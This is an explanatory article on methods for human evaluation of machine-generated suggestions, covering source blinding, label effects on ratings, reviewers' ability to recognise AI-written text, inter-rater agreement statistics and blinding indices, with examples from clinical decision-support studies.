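# Blinding, reviewer familiarity and inter-rater agreement in human evaluation of machine-generated suggestions

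## How people are asked to judge machine suggestions

In human evaluation of machine-generated suggestions, people called *reviewers* accept, reject or rate proposals from a learned system, such as a treatment for a patient, a hypothesis for a laboratory or a change to a document. Researchers use this method when there is no answer key that a computer could use to mark the proposals. An *item* is what a reviewer judges at one time, either a single suggestion or a pair to choose between. The *source* of a suggestion is the system or person that produced it. A headline score leaves out details that affect how useful the ratings are, including whether the reviewers knew the source, how well they already knew the material, the order in which they saw the items, and how closely they agreed with one another.

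### Suggestions for hospital alerts, 2023

Electronic health records interrupt clinicians with automatic alerts, for instance when someone orders a live vaccine for a patient with a weakened immune system. Clinicians override or ignore about nine in ten of these alerts, and hospital experts spend a lot of time refining the rules that trigger them. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, tested whether ChatGPT could help. They gave it the logic of seven alerts that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had already reviewed and asked which exclusions were missing. ChatGPT produced 36 suggestions. Clinical informaticians at the hospital had earlier written 29 for the same alerts.

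Four physicians and a pharmacist with experience of tuning such alerts scored all 65 suggestions. Liu and colleagues mixed the two sets, shuffled the order within each alert and hid the source of every suggestion (source blinding), though the reviewers knew that some came from a machine. Each reviewer rated their agreement with eight statements about each suggestion, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

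| Statement, in short | ChatGPT, mean | Human, mean |
|---|---|---|
| I understand it | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Its concepts are relevant | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| It would help improve the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| I can accept it unedited | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| It leads me to recommend a workflow change elsewhere | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| It may contribute to bias | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| It has the logic backwards | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| It repeats what the alert already does | 1.7 | 1.7 |
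| Overall | 3.3 | 3.6 |

The differences in usefulness, acceptance and the overall score were statistically significant; the rest were not. ChatGPT does better on the overall score than on usefulness and acceptance, the two scales a hospital would care about most. The overall score averages all eight scales after reversing the last three, so that a 1 for bias counts as a 5. Half of ChatGPT's points then come from those three scales, which reward suggestions for not being biased, backwards or redundant. Based on ratings from the same five people, 27 of the 36 suggestions averaged 3 or more overall, 15 on usefulness, and 2 on acceptance without edits.

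ChatGPT suggested adding certain biologic drugs to an alert, including "etanerfigut", which does not exist. The suggestion averaged 4.4 for usefulness and ranked in the top 20 of the 65. Reviewers pointed out the error in their written comments, so they were presumably scoring the general idea despite the made-up name, but a reader could not tell this from the score alone.

Liu and colleagues also reported an intraclass correlation of 0.86, which they interpreted as good reliability. This statistic measures how consistently reviewers score the same items, with 1 being perfect. But the 0.86 applies to the average of all five reviewers' scores, and a single reviewer's scores were much less reliable. The standard conversion to a single reviewer, r₁ = r₅ / (5 − 4r₅), gives 0.86 / 1.56, or about 0.55, which Liu and colleagues would label moderate.

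This early study tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, whose training text stopped in 2021, so the scores don't measure how current systems perform. The study's design is still more useful than its scores, and most of what follows concerns studies with similar designs.

### Why people, and in what format

Some answers can be checked against a fixed standard, such as a program's tests or the name of France's capital. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, contrasts these closed-ended tasks with open-ended ones, where several answers may be acceptable depending on the context, the goal and the audience. Automatic measures that count the words an answer shares with a reference text do not show whether advice is sound or safe. Suggestions are even harder to judge because their value depends on where they would be used. For example, the reviewers of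 the alert suggestions liked ChatGPT's idea of excluding patients on immunosuppressive therapy, but noted that someone would first have to work out which drugs and codes in the hospital's record system counted as such therapy.

Researchers can sometimes assemble a set of correct answers afterwards. In a 2024 follow-up, *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, the Vanderbilt group compared a new set of machine-generated suggestions with the hospital's log of changes to its alerts, and counted a match as helpful. People still had to do the matching by hand, which is difficult because two differently worded rules can have the same effect. The group also went back to interviewing staff about suggestions that matched no logged change.

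In the simplest method, reviewers give each suggestion a yes-or-no verdict, such as accept or reject, or correct or incorrect. The result is the proportion of suggestions that were accepted or judged correct. Reviewers tend to agree more when the boundary between the two verdicts is clear, but a rejection doesn't show whether a suggestion was nearly right or absurd.

A 1-to-5 scale, usually called a Likert scale, records degrees of quality. Its numbers are ordinal, so a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. One reviewer's 3 may also be another's 4. Averages like those in the table above treat the steps as equal, which is a common and convenient assumption.

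In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two suggestions side by side and picks the better one. This suits people who struggle to apply an absolute rating scale consistently, and it yields a win rate or, with enough pairs, a ranking. It does not measure how good each suggestion is on its own, so the winner may still be bad.

A rubric splits the judgment into separate dimensions and defines the criteria for each score. Researchers get a score on each dimension instead of one number per suggestion, but each suggestion takes more work to judge. If they want a single result, they must also decide how to combine the scores. The overall score in the alert study is one such combination.

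People are asked to judge machine suggestions in several formats, and none dominates. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They found yes-or-no verdicts in 26%, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%.

Whatever the format, the data can lack *reliability* or *validity*. Reliability is consistency, meaning that another reviewer, or the same reviewer a month later, would give the same score. Researchers measure it with coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa, which expresses the agreement among several reviewers beyond what chance would produce. Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that someone draws from it. Consistent ratings can still be invalid. As *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* points out, reviewers may agree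 with one another because they share a stable preference for longer answers, even when length has no bearing on correctness.

### Liked, as good as a person's, or effective

Ratings can be valid evidence for one claim and not for another, and people use them to support at least three: that reviewers liked a suggestion, that it is as good as a person's, and that it works. In 2026, overlapping teams of researchers in Kenya published a study bearing on each claim, which makes it unusually easy to see how much the claims differ.

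In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 primary care clinics in which a language model had advised the clinician. The physicians rated the advice helpful in 86% of the consultations, but the clinicians who received it changed nothing in 62%. The physicians judged that 115 responses contained harmful recommendations. Clinicians adopted these at least partly in 67 cases (58%), compared with a reported 22% for beneficial advice. The reviewers' approval was therefore a poor guide to what clinicians did. Even so, many publications use physician satisfaction as a proxy for quality, according to *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a 2026 study of physicians' assessments.

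A study needs human suggestions for comparison before it can say that a machine's are as good. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) collected answers from Kenyan doctors and five language models to 507 written cases. Six family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions without knowing their source. The models scored higher than the doctors on nine. On alignment with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72.

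That gap is large, but it was measured against particular doctors working in particular conditions. More than half of them had under a year's experience. They wrote by hand in a workshop, at roughly 10 to 15 minutes a case, while the prompt told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. In the alert study, the human suggestions came from informaticians who had worked through the same alerts in a structured programme. Their suggestions were rated more useful than the model's, but that model was much weaker. A claim that a model's suggestions are as good as a person's is hard to interpret without knowing who the person was and how much lower the model's score could be and still count as equally good. Liu and colleagues set out to assess whether ChatGPT's suggestions were no worse than human ones, but they fixed no such margin.

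Whether a suggestion works depends on what happens after someone follows it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial of a later version of the clinics' advice tool, with 103 clinical officers (non-physician clinicians who diagnose and prescribe) and more than 9,000 patients. Expert reviewers looked at 2,000 of the consultations and preferred the assisted ones, in which the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were about 70% higher. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial could not distinguish the effect from zero. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of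 failures, and a smaller benefit may well exist, but they could not infer it from the better-rated treatment plans.

### How such studies are run now

Health care has produced the most detailed surveys of practice. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, examined 71 studies published between 2023 and July 2025, all but one of which tested ChatGPT. (They use "reliability" for whether a model's answers deserve trust, which is a different thing from consistency between reviewers.)

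Clinicians from a single specialty were the reviewers in 51 of the 71 studies. Forty-seven studies had five or fewer reviewers, and 22 of those had only one or two. Agreement can't be measured with one reviewer, and in a panel of two, a reviewer with unusual judgments supplies half the evidence. Nine of the 45 public health studies mixed clinicians with patients, students or members of the public, but none of the 26 studies of clinical tasks mixed clinicians with other people.

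The scales were mostly generic or devised by the researchers. Five-point scales appeared in 24 studies and researchers' own rubrics in 23. Only two studies relied solely on a validated questionnaire, meaning one that others had already tested, although some of the 14 studies that combined several methods included one. Studies also defined their criteria differently, and five did not define them at all. Yang and colleagues had to classify "usefulness" as relevance in one study and as completeness or clarity in others, depending on each study's definition, so usefulness scores from different papers cannot be compared.

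Many of the researchers acknowledge such problems, most often the subjectivity of reviewers. The next most common were too few reviewers in the clinical studies, and narrow panels and a lack of standard measures in the public health studies. Some reported that reviewers interpreted the same criterion differently or could not distinguish adjacent points on the scale. Yang and colleagues also found that several studies had clinicians score how understandable or empathetic an answer would be to patients, which patients are better placed to judge.

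An earlier review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024), found that of 142 studies, 41 (29%) reported blinded reviewing, 20 (14%) used unblinded reviewing and 80 (56%) gave no information, which leaves one unaccounted for. Some of the 80 may not have needed blinding, since a study of one chatbot with no human comparison has only one source. Tam and colleagues also found the smallest panels in studies of clinical decision support, where an error could reach a patient most directly. These studies had a median of two reviewers and 22 items, while Tam and colleagues recommend six reviewers and at least 130 items.

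Language researchers do not do much better. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, the median panel had three reviewers. Only about half of the papers with more than one reviewer reported any measure of agreement, about half described the instructions given to reviewers, and none calculated in advance how many items it would need. Half of the papers also used a language model for some of the scoring, and researchers increasingly check such automated scores against human ratings of the same qualities. A fault in the human ratings then carries over into every automated score checked against them.

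## Hiding where a suggestion came from

Source blinding, which the alert study used, hides who or what produced an item from the reviewers judging it. This stops a reviewer's opinion of machines, or of colleagues, from affecting the score. But a paper that calls its reviewers "blinded" may mean something else, because researchers can hide at least four other things, each to guard against a different error.

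| What researchers hide | From whom | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The source of each item | Reviewers | Scoring the author instead of the text |
| The study's hypothesis | Reviewers | Scoring so as to help, or frustrate, the expected result |
| Other reviewers' ratings | Reviewers | Following colleagues, which inflates agreement |
| An automated score | Reviewers | Drifting towards the machine's number and so seeming to confirm it |
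| Which group is which | The analyst | Choosing exclusions or tests that favour the hoped-for group |

A study can hide the source of a suggestion from reviewers who know the hypothesis. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had four senior researchers score 32 one-page project plans, eight from human experts and 24 from language models. The reviewers did not know which were which, but all four were co-authors, so they presumably knew what the paper was testing. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the machine plans 3.51. Knowing the hypothesis does little harm as long as the source is hidden, because a reviewer who wants the machines to win can't tell which plans to favour, but it becomes a problem when the writing reveals the source.

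Some study designs make the hypothesis easy for participants to guess. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers answered five questions about the author of a text, learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, and then answered the same questions again. Some people may change their answers in such a study because they think the researchers expect them to.

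Hiding reviewers' ratings from one another matters most for measures of agreement, which are calculated as if each rating were a separate opinion. If three reviewers discuss an item before scoring it, high agreement may reflect one persuasive reviewer's influence on the others. They can still discuss the item after scoring it, provided the researchers keep the original scores. Blinding the analyst is easier. A colleague renames the groups A and B, and the analyst decides which ratings to exclude and which test to run before learning which group contains the machine's suggestions.

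Researchers sometimes also blind the people who prepare the material. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* (Asoglu, Kose and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's treatment plans for 242 gynaecological cancer cases with the decisions of a hospital tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a plan for each patient. The researcher who summarised the cases for the model did not know the board's decisions, and so could not slant the summaries towards them.

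### Knowing that a machine is involved

Reviewers may know that some suggestions came from a machine but not which ones. Papers call this blinding, but they use the same word when reviewers don't know that machines are involved at all.

Expert panels usually know that some of the suggestions they review are machine-generated. The reviewers in the alert study did, and Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues asked their reviewers to guess the origin of each plan before scoring it, without telling them how many were written by humans. A reviewer who guessed "AI" then scored the plan with that guess in mind.

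Knowing that a set contains both human and machine work can change how people judge it. In a 2019 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed participants Airbnb profiles written by people and attributed some of them to AI. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the AI attribution lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and machine profiles, a pattern known as the replicant effect. The result doesn't transfer directly to a blinded panel, because those participants saw labels and a blinded panel does not. But it suggests that people grow more suspicious when they think both kinds of author are present, and on a blinded panel that suspicion could fall on the human items too.

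To keep reviewers from knowing that any suggestions are machine-generated, researchers must either say nothing about authorship or mislead them. This is easier with members of the public than with professionals. A hospital would have to justify deceiving its own doctors, and the deception would fail as soon as one of them asked who wrote the advice. With specialists, researchers can usually only realistically aim to hide the source of each item, and they should then report what the reviewers knew about the mix of human and machine suggestions.

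### When only the label changes

Researchers can measure how much bias blinding protects against by keeping the text the same and changing only what people believe about its author. *Know Your Author* (2026) calls this a pure attribution design. The researchers took two short pieces of fiction from a single AI system and, at random, labelled them as human-written or AI-written or left them unlabelled. Comparing a machine's story with a person's would not have let them separate the effect of the label from the effect of the writing.

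In several such experiments, labeling a suggestion as machine-generated lowered its ratings. One of the studies in *Me vs. the machine?* gave everyone the same advice from ChatGPT, but told some participants that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. They were also less inclined to recommend following it.

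That design measures the effect of the label but not how good the machine's advice was compared with a person's. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both the label and the true source. The researchers gave 255 participants advice labelled as AI and 245 participants advice labelled as human, and each group saw some texts from a language model and some from people. The model's texts scored higher for quality than the human texts, at 4.05 against 3.46, whatever the label. Texts labelled as AI scored lower than those labelled as human, at 3.60 against 3.91. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.53 for the true source and 0.26 for the label.

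These figures give a rough estimate of how much blinding would change the result. If the two effects simply add, the machine would lead by 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28 points when every text is correctly labelled, and by about 0.59 points in a blinded comparison of the same texts. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who did not know which design produced the number could easily misjudge the writing or its likely reception.

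Other experiments found no significant effect from labels. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested arguments that GPT-4o wrote about four public policies, such as geoengineering and drug imports. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, told that it was a human policy expert, or told nothing about authorship. The arguments shifted support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect that shift, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Participants had noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it.

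However, people may give a text a lower rating even when it has changed their minds. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited effects beyond that. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews work in which disclosing AI use did not change readers' trust in the quality of the text, but readers thought its creator was less qualified and less hard-working.

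A label can even raise ratings. The Debrief, a science news site, reported on an experiment in which 433 participants judged health posts with or without a notice that the content had been "detected as being generated by AI". The notice made accurate posts less credible, but it often made false posts more credible. If it had simply made people more careful, it should have lowered the credibility of false posts the most.

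Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, find that the average penalty is small. Kim, Lee and Park combined 31 studies of news articles with AI or human labels and found that an AI label slightly lowered the credibility of both the source and the message. The penalty was larger when a person had actually written the article. Earlier pooled evidence on news suggested the opposite, so the effect of true authorship on the penalty remains unsettled.

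*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers much more ground, with 440 effects from 76,142 participants in two decades of experiments on consumers. It includes reactions to robots and algorithms of all kinds, not only labels on a fixed text. The average effect was d = −0.21, a mild aversion to AI, but the model's prediction for a new comparison runs from −1.20 to 0.78. An average this loose is a poor guide to any single study. Some of the differences behind it are more useful:

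| Condition | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Response is a feeling | −0.31 |
| Response is a behaviour | −0.22 |
| Response is a belief or judgment | −0.11 |
| The human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| The human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| Each participant responds to both human and AI | −0.38 |
| Each participant responds to only one | −0.19 |

The penalty has also shrunk. For beliefs and judgments, it was −0.31 in research from 2015 to 2019 and had disappeared by the 2020s (0.02), while for feelings a penalty of −0.17 remained. The advice experiment described above is even more recent and found lower quality ratings under an AI label, so the penalty on judgments has not disappeared everywhere.

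On this evidence, open ratings are most vulnerable to label effects when specialists compare a machine's advice with a colleague's and score it for warmth. The size of the effect in that setting is uncertain, because most of these experiments asked consumers or ordinary readers, who were not using a professional rubric. Even a small penalty could matter, because a label effect of 0.3 on a five-point scale would equal the whole gap in overall score between ChatGPT and the informaticians in the alert study.

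### Masked advice on glucose monitoring

In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison and hid the source. People with diabetes can wear a sensor that tracks their glucose continuously, but many find the charts hard to interpret. The researchers built a system on GPT-5.1 that explains the charts and answers patients' questions, using passages retrieved from guidelines and educational material.

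The study used 12 cases, each combining a real, anonymous glucose trace with an invented patient. Six senior UK diabetes clinicians each received two cases at random and answered 12 questions per case as they would when writing to a patient, giving 144 answers in total. The system answered the same questions once each, without access to the clinicians' answers.

The researchers then removed the authors' names and stored each answer separately, marked only with a case number and a question number. The same six clinicians reviewed the answers, with the case materials in front of them. Each of the 288 answers received ratings from three clinicians, giving 864 sets of ratings. Nobody scored their own answers or learned which other clinicians had taken part. Reviewers rated six qualities of each answer from 1 to 5, flagged any safety concerns and guessed whether a person or a language model had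 written it.

The answers still contained clues to their source. The system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians. One clinician averaged 191 words. Since all six wrote the same number of answers, the other five must have averaged about 49. Differences in structure and tone also remained, and the system's instructions had asked for plain, empathetic and non-judgmental explanations. The reviewers knew that both people and a machine had contributed, because they had written the human answers themselves and the form asked them to guess the source. They usually guessed correctly, so the masking was much weaker in practice than intended.

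The system scored 4.37 overall and the clinicians 3.58. After allowing for differences between cases and reviewers, Guo and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.78 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

| Quality | System, mean | Clinicians, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| Actionability | 4.42 | 3.43 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Clarity | 4.44 | 3.73 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
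| Guideline adherence | 4.31 | 3.82 |

The lead was about twice as large for empathy and actionability as for accuracy and adherence to guidelines. Safety flags were equally common, with three major concerns on each side and about 40 minor ones. Reviewers did not have to explain their flags, but 20 of the 23 comments they left were about the system's answers. Most of those 20 were about who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs (used for diabetes and weight loss) under National Health Service rules, a weakness that the equal flag counts did not show.

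Guo and colleagues adjusted for word count and found no sign that length explained the overall advantage of the system's longer answers. This is limited reassurance, because five of the six clinicians averaged about 49 words. There were therefore few long human answers to compare with the system's, and many of those must have come from one person.

Hiding the names ruled out the simplest explanation, that reviewers were reacting to a printed label, but the two sides still differed in other ways. The system followed instructions that closely matched the scoring form, while the clinicians wrote as they would in routine practice. One reviewer had also commented on the system's tone during its development. Guo and colleagues accept most of this, and suggest that future studies give clinicians templates and reference material too. Their ratings support the conclusion that these specialists preferred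 the system's written answers to mostly brief ones from their colleagues.

The choice of human comparison can reverse the result. In the tumour-board study, two oncologists who did not know the source scored the board's plans higher than ChatGPT-5's. One gave the board an average of 93.8 out of 100 and ChatGPT-5 89.4, and the other gave them 93.4 and 89.7. The board's plans were decisions agreed by a group of specialists, rather than a few sentences from one specialist. Both reviewers also belonged to the same university as the board. If they shared its local habits, they could have preferred its plans without recognising them, even with the source hidden.

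### Scoring before seeing the machine's score

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of 615 questions from business-school cases. A language model marks each answer against a checklist derived from the instructor's solution. They wanted to know whether people would mark the answers the same way, but worried that reviewers who saw a plausible mark from the model, with reasons attached, might simply accept it.

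So the researchers used staged unblinding, which means revealing information in a fixed order and recording a judgment before each new piece appears. Three reviewers with experience of marking business cases worked through seven steps:

1. They checked that the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own checklist, with at least three criteria.
3. They saw the model's answer for the first time and marked it against their own checklist.
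4. They saw the automated checklist and rated how acceptable it was.
5. They saw the automated score, with its reasoning, and rated that too.
6. They compared the two checklists side by side.
7. They compared the two scores and said which they preferred, or that the two were equivalent.

Patel and colleagues report results for ten answers that all three reviewers marked. When the reviewers marked independently at step 3, 40% of their scores were within ten percentage points of the automated score. They agreed with one another only slightly more often, with 46.7% of pairs of scores within the same margin. The rank correlation between human and automated scores was 0.54, so the two tended to rise and fall together but often differed.

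The results of the later steps look far more favourable. Once reviewers had seen the automated scores, they called 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred the automated score or thought it equivalent to their own. Some of the difference arises because "mainly acceptable" is an easier test than "within ten points". The machine's reasoning may also have persuaded the reviewers, rightly or wrongly. The protocol cannot separate these explanations, but it preserves a set of scores that neither could have affected. Those scores would not exist if the study had begun at step 5.

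The comparison covered only ten answers, and the two kinds of marking were not wholly independent, because reviewers could read the instructor's solution throughout and the automated checklist came from that same solution. The protocol also did not hide the source of the answers. All of them came from a language model, and the reviewers presumably knew it. The automated marker gave scores 6.4 points higher on average, which could be because the reviewers marked more harshly knowing that a machine had written the answers.

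### Whether reviewers should know

In ordinary use, a clinician who reads a suggestion on a screen knows that software produced it, and that knowledge affects what the clinician does with it. An open rating measures the reviewer's trust in the source as well as the text, and blinding leaves only the text. Blinding therefore seems to remove part of what a study should measure if the study is meant to predict what people will do with a system.

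Another reason for this objection, besides realism, is that the source can be useful evidence. A doctor who knows that a system sometimes invents drug names has a good reason to check them, and one who doesn't know may miss an invented name such as "etanerfigut". However, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* argues that a label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". That seems too strong for a reviewer who knows a particular system's record. It fits the health-post experiment much better, where a general warning about AI made falsehoods more believable. Whether disclosing the source makes reviewers more accurate probably depends on how much they know about the system beyond the fact that it is AI.

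Blinding can also alter what reviewers judge. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues put every plan into the same short template and used ChatGPT to correct typing and grammar in the human-written ones. This made the comparison fairer, but reviewers never saw the experts' plans exactly as written. When a suggestion appears inside software, much of its value may come from its layout and links to supporting evidence, which blinding often removes first.

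Approval given under blinding may also fade once people know that a machine wrote the suggestions. *LLM or Human?* describes several experiments in which people preferred machine-written answers or advertisements, but the preference weakened when they learned where these came from. A hospital that bought a system because of its blinded scores could find its staff less impressed than the reviewers were.

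Reviewers may give a low open rating because the suggestion is poor or because they distrust the system. The rating alone can't distinguish these problems, which call for different remedies. Open ratings also go out of date as attitudes change. The penalty on beliefs and judgments in the consumer research disappeared within a few years, so an open rating from 2018 partly reflects how people felt about AI at the time. A blinded rating of the same text should stay valid longer, though professional standards change too.

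The choice therefore depends on the claim being tested. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) distinguishes the effect of AI on a text, which researchers need unlabelled, actually AI-altered text to measure, from the effect of disclosure, which they need labels to measure. The same reasoning applies to suggestions. Researchers testing whether a system's suggestions are as good as a specialist's should show reviewers both kinds without revealing which is which. If they are testing whether disclosure puts people off, they should show reviewers identical suggestions under randomly assigned labels.

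To test whether clinicians will accept a system's suggestions, a study needs to let them know that the suggestions come from the system, and preferably record what they do as well as what they say. The Kenyan clinicians often changed nothing after a model had advised them, which a blinded rating of the advice could not have shown. Blinding is still useful for the reviewers who later assess the patients' care, because they are judging the result and do not need to know which clinicians had help.

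Researchers who want both measurements can tell a random half of the reviewers the source. The blinded half's scores give an estimate for the text alone, and the difference between the halves shows how knowing the source changes the scores. With a small panel, it may be more practical to have each reviewer score everything twice, although this makes the hypothesis obvious. The blinded round has to come first, and the researchers should lock those scores before revealing the source.

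## Whether reviewers can guess the source anyway

The clinicians who reviewed the glucose-monitoring advice saw no names on the answers, but they usually worked out whether a person or a machine had written them. Removing the names leaves other differences between the texts, and a reviewer who recognises the source from these can still favour or penalise it.

### Clues in the text

Length is often the easiest clue to the source, even when average lengths match. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, showed eight urologists 60 abstracts of 15 published studies. Each study had its original human abstract and one from each of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Average lengths did not differ significantly, but the human abstracts ran from 135 to 572 words and the machine ones only from 241 to 377, so a very short abstract had to be human. GPT-5.5's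 abstracts also contained about 66 numbers each, compared with 30 in the human ones. Hack and colleagues removed one clue by putting the same four section headings on every abstract.

The wording also gives clues to the source. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote each of 300 news and magazine articles, and to explain each guess. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations, with words such as "crucial" and "testament" taken as signs of a machine. Sentence structure came up in 36%, including a habit of listing exactly three things. Quotations came up in 22%, because the experts quoted in machine-written articles all sounded alike. About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned somebody called Emily or Sarah.

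Writing habits differ between models, so a reviewer who recognizes one system's text may not recognize another's. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to name the company behind a text and explain their answer. According to the models' explanations, GPT models hedge and leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini relies on clichés and invents named sources in news articles.

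Some errors also come from only one kind of source. An invented drug name like "etanerfigut" suggests a machine, and a typing mistake suggests a person. These clues make it hard for researchers to tell whether a reviewer gave a lower score because of the supposed source or because of the error itself, which is a legitimate reason.

In a small pilot with an old model, a reviewer could usually identify the machine's answers despite careful preparation. Moore, Magnante and colleagues (2024), in *Doctor AI?*, collected answers to five questions about dementia and ageing from three clinicians and GPT-3.5. They told the model to match the clinicians' average length and shuffled the answers. A fourth clinician then correctly picked the machine's answer out of four on four of the five questions, which would happen less than 2% of the time by luck. The clinician's reasons included content that seemed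 to come from the internet and an answer that was "a little bit more general". The clinician got only the third question wrong, misled by an answer that began with "yes", which the clinician did not expect from a colleague.

### How often people recognise machine text

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises earlier research in which about 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy, and training raised accuracy on other texts only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that readers could not distinguish news generated by six families of models from human writing, based on 2,318 judgments. People did somewhat better in *A moral Turing test*, where they earned money for each correct guess about who had written a justification for a moral choice. They were right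 64% of the time with one early OpenAI model and 71% with its successor.

Despite these averages, a small group of people are very good at the task. Russell and colleagues compared four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing with five who used them often. The infrequent users identified 57% of the machine articles but also mislabelled about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The frequent users, who had no training for the task, identified 93% of the machine articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. By majority vote, the five frequent users misclassified only one article in 300, even though some of the machine articles had been paraphrased or written with a prompt designed to make them sound human.

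Nine freelancers are too few to show how common this skill is, and Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five frequent users because they resembled an earlier top performer. The models are also nearly two years old. But the result matters for panels of three to five reviewers, where one heavy user of language models could recognise most of the items. Researchers can check for such users by asking reviewers how often they write with language models. Asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor substitute, because the infrequent users rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 and the frequent users at 4.4.

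Knowing the subject did not give the urologists the same advantage. They correctly identified 49% of the machine-written abstracts and 62% of the human-written ones. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right, and they rarely agreed on which abstracts came from a machine.

Reviewers who cannot recognise machine-written text themselves can ask a chatbot to identify it. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the individual author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Source blinding therefore depends partly on reviewers' cooperation, so researchers should ask them not to paste items into a chatbot.

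### Asking reviewers to guess

In a *blinding check*, researchers ask reviewers to guess the source of each item, usually with "don't know" as an option. The simplest summary is the percentage of correct guesses, but it has no obvious place for the people who were unsure. Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed an index in 2004 that includes them. For the items from one source, it is

Bang's index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

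Suppose reviewers judge 30 machine-generated items, guessing the source correctly for 18 and wrongly for 6, and answering "don't know" for the other 6. The blinding index is (18 − 6) / 30 = 0.40. It ranges from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and is 0 when there are as many right guesses as wrong ones. In *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) list cutoffs of ±0.2 or, less strictly, ±0.3, both of which the example exceeds. They call these cutoffs ad hoc and prefer to report the index with its uncertainty.

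That value alone does not show that reviewers could tell the sources apart, because they may have tended to call any item machine-generated. If they also called 18 of 30 human items machine-generated, called 6 human and were unsure about 6, the index for the human items would be −0.40, and their guesses would have been unrelated to the true source. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss an acupuncture trial that came close to this pattern. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, giving an index of 1, but so did 19 of the 21 who received a sham version. Researchers therefore need the index for both sources.

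An older index, published by James and colleagues in 1996, gives one number for the whole study. It runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, when everyone answers "don't know", with random guessing at about 0.5. It gives the most weight to "don't know", whereas Bang's index depends on the balance of right and wrong guesses. In one hypothetical trial, 15 of the 100 people in each group guess correctly and the other 85 answer "don't know". Bang's index is 0.15 for each group. James' index is 0.85, which looks like excellent blinding even though everyone who guessed was right.

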